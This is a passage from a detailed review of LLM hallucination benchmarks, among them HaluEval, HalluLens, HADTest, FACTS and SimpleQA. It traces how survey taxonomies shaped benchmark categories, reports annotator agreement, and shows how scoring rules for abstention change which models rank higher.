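Cheng and colleagues warn in the caption that the classification is "not strictly defined", because many designers had not set out these categories when they built their datasets. Their example is TruthfulQA, which has a cross under factual errors in the table even though, according to the caption, some of its questions can test for those too.

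The caveat is a good one, and the surveys would have benefited from something similar. It also affects Cheng and colleagues' argument for HalluQA, which rests partly on the claim that TruthfulQA has few questions on factual errors and HaluEval has none on imitative falsehoods. A tick or a cross can't show how many questions TruthfulQA has on factual errors. To establish that HaluEval has none on imitative falsehoods, they would have had to check its questions for common misconceptions, and they don't report doing so.

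### When a hallucination benchmark stops being one

In the appendix to *HalluLens*, Bang and colleagues list TruthfulQA and HaluEval 2.0 as factuality benchmarks, which they place outside the study of hallucination because they define hallucination by whether output is consistent with the model's input and training data, not by whether it is true. Under this definition, a model that repeats a popular myth from its training data has made a factual error but has not hallucinated.

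Under this definition, the conclusion about TruthfulQA is hard to avoid, because imitative falsehoods come from the training data. Bang and colleagues add that TruthfulQA has many questions whose answers change over time.

However, they do not apply this reasoning to every benchmark. They mention HalluQA as a contribution to evaluating hallucination in Chinese, although 175 of its questions target imitative falsehoods, much as TruthfulQA does. By their own argument, those questions should also count as a factuality test.

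They also doubt that TruthfulQA measures factuality very well. They examined the answers of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B under the usual multiple-choice scoring, which treats the option with the highest total log-probability as the model's choice. More than 200 answers marked wrong, about a quarter of the test, may have been factually correct. For example, the reference answer to who said "Sometimes a cigar is just a cigar" is that nobody knows. Llama replied that people often attribute the line to Freud but that there is no solid evidence he said it, and was marked wrong.

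Bang and colleagues are less strict about HaluEval 2.0 than the table suggests. In the text, they place it where factuality and extrinsic hallucination overlap, and say that such benchmarks could test for hallucination if they also measured how often a model declines to answer. This criticism of the scoring is fair, because an answer such as "I don't have enough knowledge" contains no factual statement and so cannot raise the macro rate. A model that refused every question would score a perfect 0%.

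The reclassification also led to advice on using other benchmarks to measure hallucination. For SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions from OpenAI, Bang and colleagues suggest using the share of attempted questions that the model gets wrong. SimpleQA's grading already marks each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. PopQA, which covers little-known subjects, would need a count of refusals before the same measure could be used.

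They consider FreshQA unsuitable because it asks about recent events, which may have happened after a model's training ended. But they note in the appendix that FreshQA could test whether a model recognizes the limits of its knowledge, which they class under extrinsic hallucination. So even within one paper, the label depends on how the questions are used.

### How one label spread

A paper can repeat a survey's label that its authors had no particular reason to check. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) presents five datasets of long solutions to difficult problems in medicine, mathematics, science, coding and Lojban, an invented language. Experts either confirmed that a solution was correct or marked where it went wrong. The datasets are for research on scalable oversight, which looks for ways to help people supervise AI systems whose work they cannot easily check.

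In their review of hallucination benchmarks, Recchia and colleagues adopt the scheme from Huang and colleagues' survey. They report that every detection benchmark in the survey except FELM, including HaluEval and SelfCheckGPT-Wikibio, "consider faithfulness hallucinations only". This matches the survey's table but is wrong about those two benchmarks, because annotators judged factual accuracy in SelfCheckGPT-Wikibio and in HaluEval's 5,000 general responses.

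*FindTheFlaws* then applies the scheme to its own dataset, which it says could count as a detection benchmark for both factuality and faithfulness. FELM is the only other dataset with both labels, and the paper calls it perhaps the closest to its own.

With correct labels, *FindTheFlaws* would have had more similar benchmarks to compare itself with, but the closest would probably still have been FELM. Recchia and colleagues point out that FELM has expert annotators, several domains, and the location and explanation of each error. Their main claim to novelty is that their problems need expert knowledge, whereas about two-thirds of FELM's prompts are school mathematics, requests for writing or recommendations, and questions from Quora or TruthfulQA. That claim does not depend on the survey's categories, so the wrong label did little harm here, but *FindTheFlaws* now passes it on to readers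 who learn about HaluEval there.

### HaluEval 2.0 and the revised survey

In at least one case, a benchmark paper changed a survey. In the first version of their survey, from November 2023, Huang and colleagues divided factuality hallucination into only two subtypes and did not subdivide them further. One was factual inconsistency, such as naming Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the Moon. The other was factual fabrication, such as making up a history of unicorns in Atlantis.

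Two months later, Li and colleagues proposed six types of factuality hallucination in the paper on HaluEval 2.0. Four of them are in the survey's revision of November 2024:

| Type in HaluEval 2.0 | Example from Li and colleagues | In the revised survey |
|---|---|---|
| Entity error | Dating the announcement of the Nokia 3510 phone to October 2002 instead of March | Under factual contradiction |
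| Relation error | Saying that the human body has more calcium than oxygen | Under factual contradiction |
| Unverifiability | Recommending a book of which nobody can find any trace | Under factual fabrication |
| Overclaim | Saying that exercise is the only way to lose weight | Under factual fabrication |
| Incompleteness | Listing eight books when the user asked for ten | Not a type |
| Outdatedness | Naming a former US president as the present one | Not a type |

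There is strong evidence that Huang and colleagues borrowed the four types from HaluEval 2.0. The types are missing from the survey's first version, and the sentence that introduces the new subtypes cites HaluEval 2.0. Much of the wording is also very similar. The shared name "entity error" is weak evidence by itself, because FRANK, the 2021 study that supplied FACTOR's categories, already used it. "Overclaim" is a more unusual label, though Huang and colleagues changed its meaning slightly, from statements that go beyond what is known to claims that lack general validity because of subjective bias.

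Their reasons for leaving out the other two types, incomplete and outdated answers, are partly guesswork. An incomplete list may contain nothing false, and Zhang and colleagues treat incompleteness as a separate fault from hallucination. Huang and colleagues discuss outdated answers in their section on causes, as a result of training data that stops at a certain date. Outdatedness is also awkward to annotate because it depends on when the annotator is working. For example, Li and colleagues gave "Donald Trump is the president" as an outdated answer, but it has since become correct again.

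Li and colleagues probably took their benchmark's broad category from Huang and colleagues' survey before the survey took its finer categories from them. They chose to study "factuality hallucination", which was the name of one of the two main branches in the survey's first version. They cite that survey and the one by Zhang and colleagues for the claim that such errors have become a main source of wrong answers, not for a definition, but the shared name suggests that they also took the category from Huang and colleagues.

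The six types had little effect on HaluEval 2.0. Li and colleagues chose its questions without using them. They collected questions from six existing datasets and, as for HaluEval, kept those on which ChatGPT's answers differed most from one another. Annotators used the types only to label the statements in 1,000 ChatGPT responses. These labels served as a check on GPT-4's judgments, which matched the annotators' 91.5% to 94.7% of the time, depending on the domain.

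The scoring even leaves out some of the types. GPT-4 labels each statement true, false or unknown, and only false statements count as hallucinations. An invented book, Li and colleagues' own example of unverifiability, would not count if GPT-4 labeled it unknown. Incompleteness would often be missed too, because GPT-4 checks the statements in an answer, not the two books missing from it. So the types the survey adopted describe errors that people found in ChatGPT's answers, but HaluEval 2.0's published scores don't show how common each type is.

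### The case for classifying benchmarks afterward

Despite these mistakes, it is still useful to sort existing benchmarks into categories that their designers never used. There are too many benchmarks for most people to read about each one, and their names don't help much. Even a rough label makes it easier to find the tests that measure whether a chatbot invents facts.

Grouping benchmarks by the type of hallucination they test can also reveal gaps that would otherwise be hard to notice. Zhang and colleagues found that most current benchmarks test fact-conflicting hallucination. For context-conflicting hallucination, in which a model contradicts its own earlier words, they could point to only two studies, from 2021 and 2022, both about an older model that fills in blanks in a text.

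Bang and colleagues concluded that no existing benchmark adequately measured extrinsic hallucination as they define it, so they built three new tests. Their observation that HaluEval 2.0 does not count refusals is useful even to readers who reject their definition.

A gap in a survey's table is reliable only if the labels are correct. None of the seven benchmarks outside the detection group in Huang and colleagues' 2023 table has the faithfulness label, which suggests that nobody was testing whether models stay faithful to a document when they write. This seems roughly right for those seven, because they mostly ask questions without supplying a document. But the table is wrong to show FELM as the only detection benchmark that covered factuality, since at least one other did.

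Many of the errors come from giving a whole benchmark one label. Huang and colleagues already had separate rows for the parts of HaluEval, HalluQA and FreshQA, but gave every row of a benchmark the same labels. A researcher testing whether a model can spot unfaithful summaries could use only HaluEval's 10,000 summarization items. Going by Zhang and colleagues' label, the researcher would pass over HaluEval, and going by Huang and colleagues' label, they would think all 35,000 items were suitable.

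## Benchmarks that took their categories from surveys

Unlike the designers of HaluEval, FELM and HalluQA, later designers had time to read the two surveys of late 2023. Three benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 clearly take their categories from one of the two:

- HADTest is a test set for hallucination detectors. Its designers, who introduced it in *HAD* along with detectors of their own, write that they "inherit and further expand" the scheme of Huang and colleagues.
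- AuthenHallu consists of real conversations between people and chatbots. Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, labelled the hallucinations as input-, context- or fact-conflicting, following the survey by Zhang and colleagues.
- The third has no name. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, sorted material from six existing datasets into five of Huang and colleagues' categories.

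| Benchmark | Survey | Changes to the categories | Where the categories enter | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HADTest | Huang and colleagues | Upper two levels kept, 11 finer categories added | Generation prompts, filters, annotation, scores | 2,248 items |
| AuthenHallu | Zhang and colleagues | None | Annotation, and a separate sorting test | 800 question-and-answer pairs |
| Liu and colleagues' collection | Huang and colleagues | Five subtypes kept, finer divisions dropped | Choice of datasets, labels, test prompts, scores | 9,852 items |

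### Adoption and mere citation

Ren and colleagues cite the survey when they list their three labels, which their annotators had to use. AuthenHallu did adopt the survey's categories, but they didn't affect which conversations it included. The team took the conversations from a collection of a million chats from 2023, grouped the users' questions by topic, and sampled each topic in proportion to its size. Without the survey, AuthenHallu would have the same 800 pairs and the same yes-or-no labels. HADTest depends on its categories much more, because GPT-4o wrote the original version of every hallucinated item to fit one of them.

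A citation in an introduction is much weaker evidence of influence. *C-FAITH* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a Chinese benchmark of 60,702 questions with six error types: factual fabrication, and errors about attributes, entities, relations, time or place, and references. The paper's first paragraph cites the surveys by Ji and colleagues and by Huang and colleagues, but only for the point that hallucination makes language models risky to use. The paper cites no one where it defines the six types. Judging by the citations alone, the surveys were only background for C-FAITH, as they were for HaluEval.

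However, C-FAITH illustrates factual fabrication with an answer about unicorns roaming Atlantis, the same example that Huang and colleagues used for that category in the first version of their survey. Two teams are unlikely to have invented this example independently, so C-FAITH probably took at least this category from the survey or from a paper that had copied it. The other types are less distinctive, and HaluEval 2.0 already had entity and relation errors.

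*From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026), a paper on detection rather than a benchmark, is a clearer example of citing survey categories without adopting them. It categorizes hallucinations "following recent surveys" and lists the three conflicting types, but then uses a different distinction. The paper aims to detect wrong facts that a model repeats on every attempt, which methods that look for inconsistent answers will miss. It uses the survey's types only to classify these errors as fact-conflicting.

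It is less clear whether two other benchmarks took their categories from surveys. *DiaHalu* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models can recognize hallucinations in whole dialogues. According to Ren and colleagues, it found that models were worse at recognizing faithfulness hallucinations than factuality ones. *DiaHalu* appeared in March 2024, four months after Huang and colleagues had divided hallucination in the same way, so it could have taken the categories from them. But both terms were in use long before, so the shared names don't show where *DiaHalu* got its categories.

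*HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark for models that follow instructions, sorts hallucinations into factual, faithfulness and instruction categories. The first two resemble the main branches of Huang and colleagues' taxonomy. Instruction hallucination is a subtype of faithfulness hallucination in their survey, but *HalluScan* gives it equal rank because many applications need a model to follow instructions exactly.

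### How the designers changed the categories

HADTest's designers kept the survey's split between factuality and faithfulness and the five subtypes below it as the upper levels of their scheme, with small changes to the names. They divided the subtypes into 11 categories and listed similar terms from earlier work for each. The scores in the table are for HAD-14B, their larger detector, with 14 billion parameters.

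| Survey subtype | Category in HADTest | Similar earlier terms | Items | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction inconsistency | Task type inconsistency | Instruction inconsistency; incorrect summarization | 40 | 63% |
| Instruction inconsistency | Task requirement inconsistency | Instruction following failure | 102 | 47% |
| Context inconsistency | Contradiction with input content | Context inconsistency; input-conflicting hallucination | 150 | 71% |
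| Context inconsistency | Baseless information | Introduction of baseless information; detached hallucination | 127 | 85% |
| Context inconsistency | Information omission | Undertranslation | 95 | 71% |
| Logical inconsistency | Contradiction within output content | Logical inconsistency; context-conflicting hallucination | 152 | 74% |
| Logical inconsistency | Structural incoherence | Oscillatory hallucination | 197 | 90% |
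| Factual contradiction | Factual recall error | Failure to memorize knowledge | 66 | 36% |
| Factual contradiction | Factual inference error | Failure to apply knowledge; time wrap | 54 | 27% |
| Factual fabrication | Fabricated entity | Invented information; generated golem | 74 | 81% |
| Factual fabrication | Fictional attribution | Virtual voice | 67 | 70% |

In this list, only three of the 11 categories have a counterpart from Huang and colleagues, and two have one from Zhang and colleagues. The rest have counterparts in work on translation, tests of knowledge and other studies of hallucination. The designers offer the list as evidence that their categories cover what earlier researchers described, so it doesn't prove where each category came from. But it suggests that they filled in the survey's outline with ideas from elsewhere.

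Huang and colleagues' survey had no clear category for a summary that adds a true detail, such as a mention of Cairo in a summary of a document about the Nile. HADTest's division of context inconsistency counts this detail as baseless information if the task requires the model to keep to the document, but not as an error if the user wanted new information. The division in effect restores the older distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination within the faithfulness branch.

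Liu and colleagues settle this in a similar way, by telling the models under test to count unsupported information as context inconsistency even if it might be true. Both teams adopted the same survey category and had to complete its definition before they could use it.

Two of the categories HADTest added, information omission and structural incoherence, stretch the meaning of "hallucination" quite far, because they can include outputs that say nothing false. In the example of information omission, a model asked to correct the spelling in "The dog barked loudley at it's foe" answers "The dog barked loudly." The example of structural incoherence is a recipe that lists the milk twice. The two categories make up 292 of the 1,124 hallucinated items (26%), so an overall HADTest score partly measures how well a detector notices omissions and repetition.

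HADTest leaves out the finest divisions of the revised survey, such as the one between entity and relation errors. Instead, it splits contradictions by whether they involve one fact or several, and fabrications by whether they invent a thing or invent something about a real thing. It has no category for overclaims. HADTest's designers cite the survey with its 2023 date, but their term "fact contradiction" is closer to the revision's wording than to the first version's "factual inconsistency". They may therefore have seen the revision and preferred their own divisions.

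Liu and colleagues then used HADTest as one of their six datasets and merged its four factual categories back into the survey's factual contradiction and factual fabrication. They made similar decisions for their other datasets. For example, they counted "subjective" statements in FAVABench, a set of annotated ChatGPT and Llama responses, as overclaims. They took some of their logical inconsistencies from ROSCOE, whose annotators marked contradictions in step-by-step reasoning in response to a question that also mentioned incoherence. They acknowledge that such mappings can introduce mismatches because the datasets define errors differently.

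### How well people agreed on the categories

None of these projects reports how often annotators agreed when each chose freely among the categories, which is the most direct test of whether people can apply a scheme.

For HADTest, two annotators judged whether each item fitted the category GPT-4o had aimed for and met some further criteria. Of the 1,240 items, 66% passed, and the designers edited many of the others until they qualified. The annotators agreed 80.56% of the time. Because most items passed, chance alone would produce well over 50% agreement, so the corresponding kappa is only about 0.5. The annotators were also checking a proposed label, which is easier than choosing one of 11.

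C-FAITH reports a similar check. A Chinese language model wrote the questions and wrong answers and labelled each wrong answer, and three people then judged whether 300 of the labels were right. They accepted 76% of the labels before an automatic filter and 94% after it. Their agreement was reasonably good, with Krippendorff's alpha values of 0.82 and 0.71.

AuthenHallu has the least evidence on this point. Three annotators labelled the same 200 conversations and reached a kappa of 0.591 on whether a response contained a hallucination. Ren and colleagues report no agreement figure for the category of hallucination. A single annotator labelled the other 200 conversations.

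An example from Ren and colleagues suggests why a figure for annotator agreement on the categories would be useful. A user asks whether an object falling from 100 metres hits the ground with the same energy it gains when lifted to that height. The model answers that the energies differ, then gives the same formula for both. Ren and colleagues label this fact-conflicting because the energies are equal. But the answer also contradicts itself, so another annotator could reasonably call it context-conflicting. Each response gets only one category, and there is no rule for choosing when two fit.

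This may partly explain why only 9 of the 251 hallucinated responses in AuthenHallu are context-conflicting, while 157 are fact-conflicting and 85 are input-conflicting. Ren and colleagues also kept only conversations with exactly two questions and two answers, which probably contributed because it left the model little earlier text to contradict.

### Do the categories reveal differences between models?

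Liu and colleagues provide the best evidence that they do. They compared five decision models with OpenAI's gpt-6-sol, an ordinary language model. A decision model chooses from a fixed set of verdicts and returns a probability for each. The table shows balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of hallucinated items that a model catches and the share of sound items that it passes. Guessing gives 50%. The last column is the unweighted average of the other five columns.

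| Model | Factual contradiction | Factual fabrication | Context inconsistency | Logical inconsistency | Instruction inconsistency | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-sol | 81.6% | 82.1% | 82.7% | 77.1% | 78.9% | 80.5% |
| pplx | 78.9% | 79.9% | 82.7% | 73.3% | 71.1% | 77.2% |
| jev | 75.0% | 80.7% | 82.5% | 69.0% | 61.8% | 73.8% |
| gpt-6-luna | 77.8% | 82.7% | 64.0% | 67.0% | 54.2% | 69.1% |
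| clef | 72.1% | 71.2% | 68.2% | 61.3% | 64.5% | 67.5% |
| d1 | 67.8% | 70.5% | 75.8% | 58.5% | 62.5% | 67.0% |

gpt-6-luna and clef have similar average scores, but gpt-6-luna is 11 points better at spotting fabrications and 10 points worse at spotting violated instructions. The better choice therefore depends on which of these errors the user needs to catch.

Even within a single category, equal scores can hide different kinds of errors. On context inconsistency, pplx and gpt-6-sol are tied, but pplx missed 31.5% of the hallucinated responses and wrongly flagged few sound ones, while gpt-6-sol missed only 5.9% of the hallucinated responses and wrongly flagged 28.8% of the sound ones.

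The type of hallucination may not cause these differences, because each type comes from different datasets. However, HADTest and FAVABench both contain factual contradictions and fabrications, so Liu and colleagues could compare the two types within each dataset. All six models scored 12 to 18 points higher on fabrications in HADTest, but there was no consistent gap in FAVABench. This is probably because HADTest's fabrications were deliberately generated with GPT-4o, and inventions such as a "chromoflare device" are easy to recognize. The FAVABench errors occurred in ordinary model responses.

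The same problem affects HADTest's own scores. HAD-14B's F1 score is 70% or more for both kinds of fabrication and below 40% for both kinds of contradiction, but some of that gap probably comes from how GPT-4o invents things. The designers also found that adding Wikipedia passages raised the score for factual inference errors from 27% to 52%, but for factual recall errors only from 36% to 38%. This is surprising because I would expect looking up a single fact to be the easier case. However, these categories have only 54 and 66 items, so I would not read much into the result unless it is replicated.

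The designers publish scores by category only for HAD-14B, so HADTest can't yet show whether detectors differ by category. Weighted by the number of items in each category, these scores imply that HAD-14B chose the right label for 76% of items, but the main results give 83%. The two sets of figures probably come from different versions of the model.

C-FAITH reports results by hallucination type for 16 models, and most are weak on entities, dates and places. One exception is a pair of Chinese models with similar overall hallucination rates on open questions, Doubao-pro-32k (35%) and Qwen-2.5-72B (33%). Doubao hallucinated more on questions designed to draw out fabrications (44% versus 34%) but less on dates and places (41% versus 46%).

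Some of C-FAITH's categories are too small for such comparisons. Nearly all the relation-error rates are multiples of 1/33, and nearly all the reference-error rates are multiples of 1/30, so these categories seem to have only about 33 and 30 questions. If so, GPT-4o's lead over DeepSeek-V3 on relation errors, 15.15% against 18.18%, is a difference of one question.

On AuthenHallu, Qwen-3-32B and Gemma-3-27B detected hallucinations about equally well, with F1 scores of 64% and 62%. But when Ren and colleagues told the models that a response was hallucinated and asked for its category, Gemma's average score was 70% and Qwen's was 41%. Gemma therefore applied the survey's definitions more as the annotators did. Ren and colleagues don't break down the detection results by category, so the results don't show which kinds of hallucination each model misses.

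They also conclude that models are relatively good at identifying fact-conflicting hallucinations, but this may only reflect how common these hallucinations are. A program that always answered "fact-conflicting" would get an F1 score of 77% for that category. Of the six models tested on single responses, only Gemma did better, with 79%, and it identified none of the nine context-conflicting cases.

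### HalluLens: a taxonomy written for a benchmark

Bang and colleagues took a different approach in HalluLens. They kept the names "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" from the survey by Ji and colleagues but rewrote the definitions before designing any new tests:

- Intrinsic hallucination is output that is inconsistent with the input the model was given. This includes additions that the input doesn't support.
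- Extrinsic hallucination is output that is inconsistent with the model's training data and that the input neither supports nor refutes.

Under these definitions, even a true answer can be a hallucination. Suppose a document says that Cape Town hosted the 2024 Summer Olympics. A model that answers "Paris" when asked what the document says has hallucinated, even though Paris was the actual host. A model whose training data end in 2023 does not hallucinate if it names Tokyo as the latest host, although that answer is out of date.

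HADTest gives "Barcelona", as an answer to where the footballer Lionel Messi plays now, as one example of a factual recall error. Bang and colleagues would not count that answer as a hallucination if the training data placed him there.

HalluLens argues that a benchmark needs a clear taxonomy first, because many existing benchmarks either don't specify which hallucinations they test or use categories that conflict with one another, which makes their results hard to combine. It also argues that hallucination and factuality need different remedies. Teaching a model to decline when it is unsure reduces hallucination but adds no knowledge, while giving it access to outside sources can correct outdated facts. A developer who measures both with a single score can't tell which remedy is working.

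This is a good argument for defining categories first, but it doesn't show that these are the right ones. Redefining "extrinsic" also gave the word yet another meaning, which has not stayed fixed. Cossio defines extrinsic hallucination as output inconsistent with "training data or reality", which includes the factual errors that Bang and colleagues wanted to exclude.

### The HalluLens tests and their results

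For intrinsic hallucination, Bang and colleagues selected three existing benchmarks. The taxonomy shaped only the three new tests, all for extrinsic hallucination:

- PreciseWikiQA has 5,000 short questions. A language model writes each one from a section of a Wikipedia page, and the pages range from obscure to well known.
- LongWiki has 250 prompts that call for at least a paragraph. Another model breaks each answer into separate claims and checks them against Wikipedia. Bang and colleagues deliberately avoided web searches, which could bring in facts newer than the training data.
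- NonExistentRefusal asks about things that don't exist. About 8,000 prompts use invented names of animals, plants, bacteria and medicines, made by mixing parts of real names. Another 1,950 concern invented businesses, events and products.

The designers can generate new questions for each evaluation, so developers can't train a model on the answers. Repeating PreciseWikiQA three times changed the scores by about one percentage point or less on average.

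The definition of extrinsic hallucination also determined the scoring. Wikipedia is presumably in the training data, so a model should answer PreciseWikiQA's questions, and declining to answer counts as a separate fault. When a question is about something invented, declining is the correct response. The table gives results for six of the 13 models, all from 2024 or earlier.

| Model | Declined real questions | Wrong when it answered | Right, out of all questions | LongWiki F1 score | Accepted invented things |
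|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4% | 45% | 53% | 76% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57% | 27% | 32% | 62% | 7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20% | 50% | 40% | 60% | 41% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 57% | 56% | 19% | 59% | 37% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83% | 48% | 9% | 51% | 13% |
| Mistral 7B | 8% | 81% | 17% | 46% | 86% |

A single score would hide the models' different strengths and weaknesses. GPT-4o gave the most correct answers but was six times as likely as Llama 3.1 405B to describe something that doesn't exist. Llama 3.1 405B was the most reliable when it answered, but it declined more than half of the real questions.

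Llama 3.1 8B accepted only 13% of the invented things, but it also declined 83% of the real questions, so it may just decline nearly everything rather than recognize what is invented. GPT-4o accepted far more invented things, yet it separated real from invented much better, declining 4% of the real questions and rejecting 58% of the invented things. The comparison is rough because the two tests word their questions differently.

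All 13 models accepted invented species and medicines as real more often than invented businesses, events and products. GPT-4o accepted 66% of the first group and 19% of the second. Bang and colleagues reverse this result at one point in their text, but their figures show the pattern given here. A made-up Latin name such as "Penapis lusitanica" probably looks much like thousands of real ones.

### Can outsiders check the training data?

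This definition of extrinsic hallucination is hard to apply, mainly because outsiders usually can't inspect a model's training data. Developers of commercial models rarely publish it, and even published data would be too large to search by hand for every claim. So a researcher may not be able to tell whether a wrong answer is inconsistent with the training data or repeats a mistake in it.

Bang and colleagues assume that most advanced models have trained on Wikipedia, so they use it as a substitute for the training data. They use invented things to stand for whatever the training data lacks. Both assumptions are reasonable, but the first leaves a gap. Under their definition, an answer is not a hallucination if any part of the training data supports it, yet PreciseWikiQA checks answers only against Wikipedia. If a model repeats a false date it learned from another website, the test wrongly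 counts the answer as a hallucination.

In practice, PreciseWikiQA is close to an ordinary test of factual knowledge that also counts refusals. Bang and colleagues found that it ranks models similarly to SimpleQA, a factuality test. Counting refusals separately is an improvement, but it doesn't depend on the new definition.

NonExistentRefusal applies the definition better. If nobody has ever written about a bookstore, no training data can support a description of it, and a researcher can know this without seeing the data. An invented name could still belong to something real. Bang and colleagues searched the web for the invented businesses, events and products, but checked the mixed names of species and medicines only against the databases they had used to create them.

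## Recent benchmarks organized by other distinctions

Some prominent recent benchmarks use none of the surveys' categories. Google's FACTS Leaderboard divides its questions by where the model should get its information. OpenAI's SimpleQA and its successors grade each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

### FACTS: four sources of information

Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, describe four tests that Google released that December with Kaggle, a platform for data science competitions. (Their first author is not the Cheng of HalluQA.) The headline FACTS Score is a model's average accuracy on the four:

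- Parametric has 2,104 short questions that the model must answer from memory, such as who played harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files*.
- Search has 1,884 questions that usually require several web searches, such as the sum of the birth years of three Olympic boxers. Every model uses the same search engine.
- Grounding supplies a document of up to 32,000 tokens and tells the model to answer a request using only that document.
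- Multimodal has 1,522 questions about images, which combine what the image shows with what the model knows.

The designers made this division because a model that summarizes documents well may be poor at answering from memory, and vice versa. They cite no hallucination survey for the division, although they do cite FELM and TruthfulQA.

The scores from December 2025, which predate the models of 2026, support this reason:

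| Model | Parametric | Search | Grounding | Multimodal | FACTS Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% | 69.0% | 46.1% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2% | 63.9% | 74.2% | 46.9% | 62.1% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% | 69.6% | 44.1% | 61.8% |
| o3 | 57.1% | 74.8% | 36.2% | 39.9% | 52.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.7% | 60.0% | 69.9% | 41.0% | 50.4% |

Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) includes separate tests for answering from memory (Parametric) and keeping to a document (Grounding). OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash have similar overall scores, but o3 is far better on Parametric and far worse on Grounding. The suite's announcement highlights that Gemini 3 Pro made 35% fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Pro on Parametric and 55% fewer on Search. On Grounding, however, Gemini 3 Pro scored about five points lower. Across all 15 models tested, the correlation between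 Parametric and Grounding scores is only about 0.33.

Small differences in Grounding scores may not mean much, because the two models that judge the answers make many mistakes. On 320 responses that people also checked, the published figures imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash caught about half of the ungrounded responses. GPT-5 caught about two-thirds but wrongly rejected 27% of the grounded ones. Still, these errors probably don't explain a gap as large as the one between o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

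### SimpleQA's three grades

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 questions that each have a single short answer. One question is which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. "Wout Weghorst" counts as correct, "Virgil van Dijk" as incorrect, and "I don't know" as not attempted.

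The third grade is meant to test whether models "know what they know". An ideal model would answer as many questions correctly as it could and skip the ones it was unsure about. The paper cites TruthfulQA, HaluEval, FELM and HalluQA as related benchmarks, but no survey of hallucination.

Once a test has a third grade, its designers must decide what a non-answer is worth. SimpleQA's main score is an F-score that combines the share of all questions the model got right with the share of attempted questions it got right. If *c* answers are correct, *i* are incorrect and *n* are missing, it works out as:

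F = 2c / (2c + 2i + n)

Wei and colleagues point out that this score always rewards a guess that is more than 50% likely to be right, and it can also reward less likely guesses. Turning a non-answer into a guess adds 1 to the formula's denominator, and adds 2 to the numerator if the guess is right, so guessing raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is more than half the model's current F-score. For GPT-4o, which scored 38.4%, that threshold was about 19%.

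As an alternative, they suggest giving one point for a correct answer, zero for not answering, and a penalty of *p* points for a wrong answer. Guessing then raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above p/(p + 1), a threshold that *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) also derives. A penalty of 1 sets the threshold at 50%, and a penalty of 9 sets it at 90%.

The way wrong answers are scored can change which model ranks higher. GPT-4o got 38.2% of the questions right and 60.8% wrong, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 28.9% right and 36.1% wrong and declined the rest. GPT-4o has the higher F-score, 38.4% to 35.0%. If each wrong answer instead lost one point, Claude would rank higher, with a score of about −7 to GPT-4o's −23.

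Other researchers have applied the three grades to different kinds of questions. *SealQA* (2025) uses them for models that search the web, and *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) uses them to regrade answers to TruthfulQA. Under these grades, "I don't know" counts as neither truthful nor a hallucination. TruthfulQA's own scoring counts it as truthful, and HalluQA usually counts it as a hallucination.

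### SimpleQA Verified and the guessing game

*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) cuts SimpleQA to 1,000 questions. It removes wrong reference answers and near-duplicates, such as most of the 119 questions on when Colombian municipalities were founded. It takes its three grades and F-score from the original SimpleQA (Wei and colleagues) rather than from any survey.

SimpleQA Verified moved the boundary between two of SimpleQA's grades, "incorrect" and "not attempted". Suppose a model is asked for the names of Barack Obama's children and lists three possible pairs without choosing one. This answer is incorrect under SimpleQA's grading instructions but not attempted under SimpleQA Verified's. Haas and colleagues made the change so that a model gains nothing by listing guesses, but it also means that the two tests' counts of incorrect answers aren't quite comparable.

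Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest F-score at launch, 55.6%. Claude Opus 4 scored 28.3% because it attempted only about a third of the questions. When it did answer, it was almost as accurate as Gemini 2.5 Pro (54.1% against 55.9%). In December 2025, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3 Pro answered 72.1% correctly. These scores are for models without tools. With tools, models answer nearly every question correctly, so the test is useful only for measuring what they remember.

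The research group Epoch AI also runs *SimpleQA Verified*, but since August 27, 2026 it has told models that this is "a guessing game, not a test" and that wrong answers carry no penalty. Epoch AI explains on its page for the benchmark that models had differed widely in how often they declined to answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 had declined 82% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2%. With the new instruction, the models that Epoch AI retested declined under 1% of the questions on average, down from 15%.

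Epoch reports only the share of correct answers. The grader can still mark an answer as not attempted, but few answers now get that grade. The score is a sensible way to compare models' knowledge, but it no longer shows whether a model that hasn't been told to guess will abstain when it lacks the answer.

### AA-Omniscience

In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) told models that admitting ignorance is better than answering wrongly. They work at Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, and wrote the benchmark to help people choose a model for work in fields such as law, health and software. It launched with 6,000 questions.

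Jackson and colleagues added a fourth grade, partially correct, for answers that are accurate but not at the right level of detail. For example, if the heating value of coal coke is 24.8 in the units requested, "25" is partially correct. The main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, which is the same as SimpleQA's alternative score with a penalty of 1 for each incorrect answer. They argue that most tests reward guessing, which is a cause of some hallucination according to one theory. They cite no survey, but they do cite HalluLens, mainly to explain that they check answers against authoritative sources instead of the model's input or training data.

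When Artificial Analysis launched *AA-Omniscience*, the best of 36 models scored 4.8, and a model that declined every question would have come fourth with a score of 0. By October 2026, scores had risen so much that the company removed the questions that had become too easy. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard with 67, although most models score lower on this version than on the original.

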